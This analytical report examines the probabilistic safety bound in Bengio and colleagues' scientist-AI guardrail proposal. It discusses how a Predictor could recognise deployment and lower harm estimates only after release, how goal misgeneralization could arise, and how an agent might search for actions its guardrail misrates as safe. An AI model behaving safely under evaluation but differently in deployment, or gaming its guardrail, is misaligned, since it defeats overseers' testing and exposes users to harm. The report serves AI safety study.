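They also require only the training process to be symmetric, not every Predictor it might produce. Symmetric training could therefore still produce a Predictor that steered towards +10, provided that it was equally likely to produce the mirror image. The symmetry removes any bias towards a particular outcome, but the safety bound is needed to show that steering is rare.

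### The safety bound

The bound concerns a harmful event, H, that the designers specify in advance, such as the system escaping human oversight. A Predictor counts as dangerous if releasing it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. These log-odds are calculated from the honest posterior, which is the exact posterior that the Predictor is trained to approximate.

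During training, a single number called the loss measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the posterior. It is zero only if they match on every question. Bengio and colleagues divide the possible losses into narrow bands, so that all the Predictors in one band are about equally inaccurate. They then define two quantities:

- **R_shell** describes networks before training, when their weights are random. Some fraction of the networks in each band is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions.
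- **C_bad** limits how much training can make things worse. At every step of training, the dangerous fraction of a band may be at most C_bad times what it was among the random networks in that band.

The theorem is:

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Suppose, with invented numbers, that at most one random network in a billion is dangerous in each band, and that training multiplies this fraction by at most 100. After training, at most one Predictor in ten million is dangerous in each band. The overall probability of a dangerous Predictor is an average of these fractions, weighted by how likely training is to end up in each band, so it is also at most one in ten million.

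The same reasoning applies at every step, so the bound covers dangerous Predictors that training might produce before it reaches an accurate one. But the theorem requires only that C_bad be finite. If C_bad were a billion in this example, the bound would be 1, which every probability satisfies. The safety argument therefore depends on the reasons for thinking both numbers are small.

For R_shell, the main reason is that serious harm would require many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine a scientist AI that guards a mental-health chatbot, where H is severe harm to a large number of initially healthy users. The chatbot would have to influence each user gradually, and the guardrail would have to misjudge its replies as safe again and again. With 100 critical replies for each of 100 users, that makes 10,000 errors. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and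 the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is:

0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

They add that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. R_shell is the actual fraction of Predictors that make the whole pattern of errors. Bengio similarly argued in his 2025 talk that agentic predictors take up an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors.

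They argue that C_bad should be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors. Training could favour them only by accident, if danger happened to correlate with something that training does respond to. They suggest checking for this by comparing Predictors with similar losses to see whether measurements available during training, such as the size of the weight updates, predict which ones are dangerous.

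Nobody can calculate either number directly. Bengio and colleagues propose training many networks independently and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. This search would refute the claim that R_shell is small if it found many, but it could not prove the claim, even if it found none.

A critic of the 2025 proposal imagined developers drawing random weights repeatedly until they found a network with a low loss, and doubted that anyone would think this safer than ordinary training. R_shell describes exactly such networks, so anyone who shares the doubt has reason to question whether R_shell is small among highly accurate Predictors, where it matters most.

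### One feature behind ten thousand errors

Bengio and colleagues list, among the harms their theorem is meant to cover, an AI that behaves safely in monitored evaluations and differently in deployment. But they don't work out how self-location would affect the bound, so the test that follows is this report's own analysis.

Suppose one Predictor in a million, within some band, has an internal feature that is active only in deployment and lowers every estimate of harm. Each of these Predictors would make all 10,000 errors in the chatbot example. The dangerous fraction would be at least one in a million instead of 10^−20,000, even if ten times as many errors were needed. A representation of "this network is now in deployment" could be such a feature, because it would be active during every critical conversation and inactive throughout training.

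The appendix to the 2026 paper allows for this possibility. It describes the ways a Predictor can differ from the posterior as directions in a space with an enormous number of dimensions, very few of which lead to the harm. If all directions were equally common, dangerous Predictors would be extremely rare. Bengio and colleagues warn that they may not be rare if the harmful directions line up with ones along which many Predictors differ with little change in the loss. Some directions are much more common than others because networks reuse their internal features, so a change to one feature can alter thousands of answers together.

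This can happen without self-location. A feature meaning "this question comes from a customer" would be active in the same conversations, and a network could learn it from general knowledge about how customers write. So preventing a network from identifying itself would leave much of the problem unsolved.

A feature that lowered all estimates of harm would not defeat every guardrail, either. The release rule in the 2026 design depends on how much an answer raises the odds of harm. In the earlier toxin example, the answer raised them from 1:99 to 30:70. If a deployment feature divided all odds of harm by ten, the answer would raise them from 0.1:99 to 3:70. That is the same 42-fold increase, so the system would still withhold the answer. The rule would fail only if the feature reduced the estimated difference that releasing the answer makes.

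A guardrail with a fixed limit is easier to defeat. If it blocks actions with more than a 5% probability of harm, dividing the odds of harm by ten lowers a 30% estimate to about 4%, and the guardrail allows the action.

Estimates of harm can also be lower in deployment than in testing without being wrong. Suppose testers write a set of suspicious requests so that half come from people with harmful plans, while among real customers only one suspicious request in a thousand does. If a request contains a detail that is ten times as common when the plans are harmful, the probability of a harmful plan is about 91% in the test and about 1% in deployment, and both figures are accurate. A guardrail that blocks requests when this probability exceeds 5% would block the request in the test and allow it after release.

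This pattern doesn't come from a hidden goal, but it could still cause harm. If 10,000 requests each carried a 1% risk, about 100 would turn out to be harmful. Even an exact copy of the posterior would give the same estimates. Bengio and colleagues therefore separately assume that the honest posterior would be safe behind the same guardrail, and they warn that many individually acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable risk.

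### Errors that appear only in deployment

The loss is an average over the training questions. If only one in ten million of them looks like a question from deployment, a Predictor could answer all such questions badly and have almost the same loss as an honest one. Training would therefore do little to remove it, and developers could not detect it from its loss. It would still count as dangerous under the theorem, which defines danger by what happens after release.

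Bengio and colleagues partly address this problem by requiring training to give at least a fixed minimum of its weight to safety questions, which include every question whose answer could change the probability of H. Since the Predictor has no memory, it gives the same answer in training and deployment to a question that has exactly the same form in both, apart from differences in how developers run the network. Training also penalizes mutually inconsistent probabilities, so developers could include realistic deployment questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

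But the minimum applies to safety questions as a whole, so developers could satisfy it by giving them 10% of the weight even if hardly any resembled real use. To make more of them resemble it, developers would have to imitate deployment, for example by adding invented records with future dates or the clutter found in customers' messages. They can't be sure of finding every cue that a network might use to recognize deployment.

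The paper's accuracy argument also assumes that, as training continues, the share of deployment questions on which the Predictor differs noticeably from the posterior shrinks to zero. If so, a feature that spoiled answers throughout deployment would eventually disappear. Whether this assumption holds depends on how well the training questions cover real use.

A small error rate can also produce many errors. A system that answers a billion questions a day and errs on one in a million makes 1,000 errors a day, so it would reach the 10,000 of the chatbot example in ten days. The errors would have to fall on the critical questions. That is unlikely by chance, but not if one feature causes all the errors. The safety bound doesn't need the assumption. Bengio and colleagues use the assumption for a simpler fallback result, which is that with enough training the guarded system becomes as safe as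 the honest posterior behind the same guardrail.

Their most persuasive reply is that training doesn't reward a Predictor for underestimating harm after release, so a network could learn to do this only by accident. Networks usually extend what they have learned to similar questions, and a feature that reversed accurate estimates in deployment would add complexity with no benefit in training. This is a good reason to expect such features to be uncommon, but it doesn't support a figure like 10^−20,000.

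### A goal that training never rewarded

Self-location would be most dangerous in a network that had acquired a goal. Without information about its stage, such a network would be about as likely to misbehave in a test as after release, so its developers would have a chance to notice. If it could recognize deployment, it could wait until then to misbehave. Keeping information about its stage from the network is therefore still useful as a second safeguard, even if the 2026 argument doesn't depend on it.

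Even without a reward for it, a goal might arise through what Bengio and colleagues call goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that fits the intended behaviour in training but leads to different behaviour afterwards. Two possible goals for a Predictor are "give accurate answers" and "keep the error of this network's answers low". On a fixed dataset they lead to the same answers, because no answer can change what has already happened. After release, the second goal favours the calming forecast of 0 for the bank. To act on this difference, the network would have to represent that people were now reading its answers, so self-location would make a harmless goal harmful.

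The 2026 design makes this harder because the scaffold, not the Predictor, selects the published figure, searching for one that matches the Predictor's reply. For 0 to be published, the Predictor would have to answer that a forecast of 0 would make a run impossible, when the true probability would be 10%. Training is supposed to cover this type of question.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued that hidden goals are improbable because the instructions for an agent would make a theory longer, and the prior penalizes longer theories. They added that planning would use computing capacity the network needs for prediction, so its forecasts would get worse.

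The first of these points applies to theories in the world model, not to a process hidden in the network's weights. Bengio and colleagues (2026) recognize this and treat such a process as a difference between the network and the posterior. Unless the process appeared in the Explainer's stated reasons, it could be dangerous only through coordinated errors, so the argument again depends on R_shell and C_bad.

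The argument about computing capacity applies to networks, but its strength is unclear. A Predictor that forecasts how people and AI agents behave already has to represent plans and goals. A hidden process might be able to reuse those representations with little extra capacity.

### When people act on the answers

Some critics reject the distinction between predicting and acting. One pointed out that a developer could train a network to classify chess moves by quality. If someone then plays the moves it rates highest, the classifier plays chess without any internal change. The critic concluded that a system isn't safe just because its outputs can be described as predictions.

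A good reply is that agents and predictors respond differently when people change how they use the outputs. If the player started making the worst-rated move every time, an agent that wanted to win and knew about the new rule would give its best moves the lowest ratings. The classifier would rate moves as before and lose. Powerful agents are worrying because their outputs adapt to bring about a result even when people try to prevent it. An honest predictor's outputs depend on what is true, whatever people do with them.

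This test also shows that a system can adapt its answers to how they are used only if it has some information about that use, which could come from self-location or a cue that works the same way. That information isn't enough by itself, because a classifier given the player's new rule would still have nothing leading it to change its ratings.

The reply doesn't make every use of a predictor safe. If someone asks a predictor how to cure cancer and carries out the steps it gives, those steps might include building a dangerous agent. Bengio and colleagues accept that the system as a whole can be agentic even if the Predictor isn't, and they exclude deliberate misuse from their guarantee. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, quotes him as saying that the guarantee is only that the AI won't do something bad "of its own accord".

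The same critic doubted that a system that forms hypotheses about the world would lack situational awareness. It might be uncertain about its own position, but a sufficiently powerful one would probably form hypotheses about itself too. This objection is strong against the argument from ignorance but much weaker against the 2026 paper, whose proposed Predictor can forecast its own effects.

The critic also suggested that lasting errors in a world model could have the same effect as lasting goals, even if the model had no hidden agenda. If a Predictor always overestimated the benefits of one kind of policy, governments that trusted it would keep moving toward that kind of policy. The safety bound covers such errors only when they would raise the probability of the specified harm by more than the limit. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm caused by honest, uncoordinated mistakes, but it is unclear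 whether a single persistent bias counts as such a mistake or as a coordinated pattern.

If a method reduces both agency and ability for a given amount of computing power, developers may use more computing power to catch up, which might restore some of the agency. It is unclear whether this would restore more agency than the method removed. Bengio expects ability to increase instead, because he thinks the system could benefit from training on what is true.

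### Building an agent from the Predictor

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio conceded that the way he presented the idea "could have been better". He had concentrated on predictors without goals, while companies and their customers want agents. He said a guardrail doesn't need to be an agent, because blocking a bad action requires only a forecast of its harm. The next step in his programme is to build an agent from the Predictor itself.

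Turning the Predictor into an agent would involve asking it how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and then choosing actions based on the answers. Wiblin reminded Bengio that people had once criticized the plan because this conversion seemed too easy. Bengio now sees that ease as an advantage, provided that the agent keeps the Predictor's safety properties.

He sees over-optimization as the main danger. A capable enough agent could search for actions that the Predictor wrongly rates as safe, much as users search for prompts that get round a chatbot's restrictions. Part of his solution is for the Predictor to estimate how reliable each of its answers is, so that the system can reject actions whose safety ratings are unreliable. He said that the mathematics behind the Predictor's guarantees could be extended to agents of this kind, but the July 2026 paper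 leaves their safety for future work.

An agent would also need much more information about its own position than a system that only answers questions. To judge whether an action will succeed, the Predictor has to know which accounts, machines or robots the system controls, what the system has already done and who is watching. The scaffold could provide all of this in the third person, but it could no longer follow the 2025 advice to leave the AI out of the question. The Predictor could easily recognize deployment from such a complete description in every question, so safety would depend almost entirely on the Predictor's disinterest and the scaffold's explicit checks.
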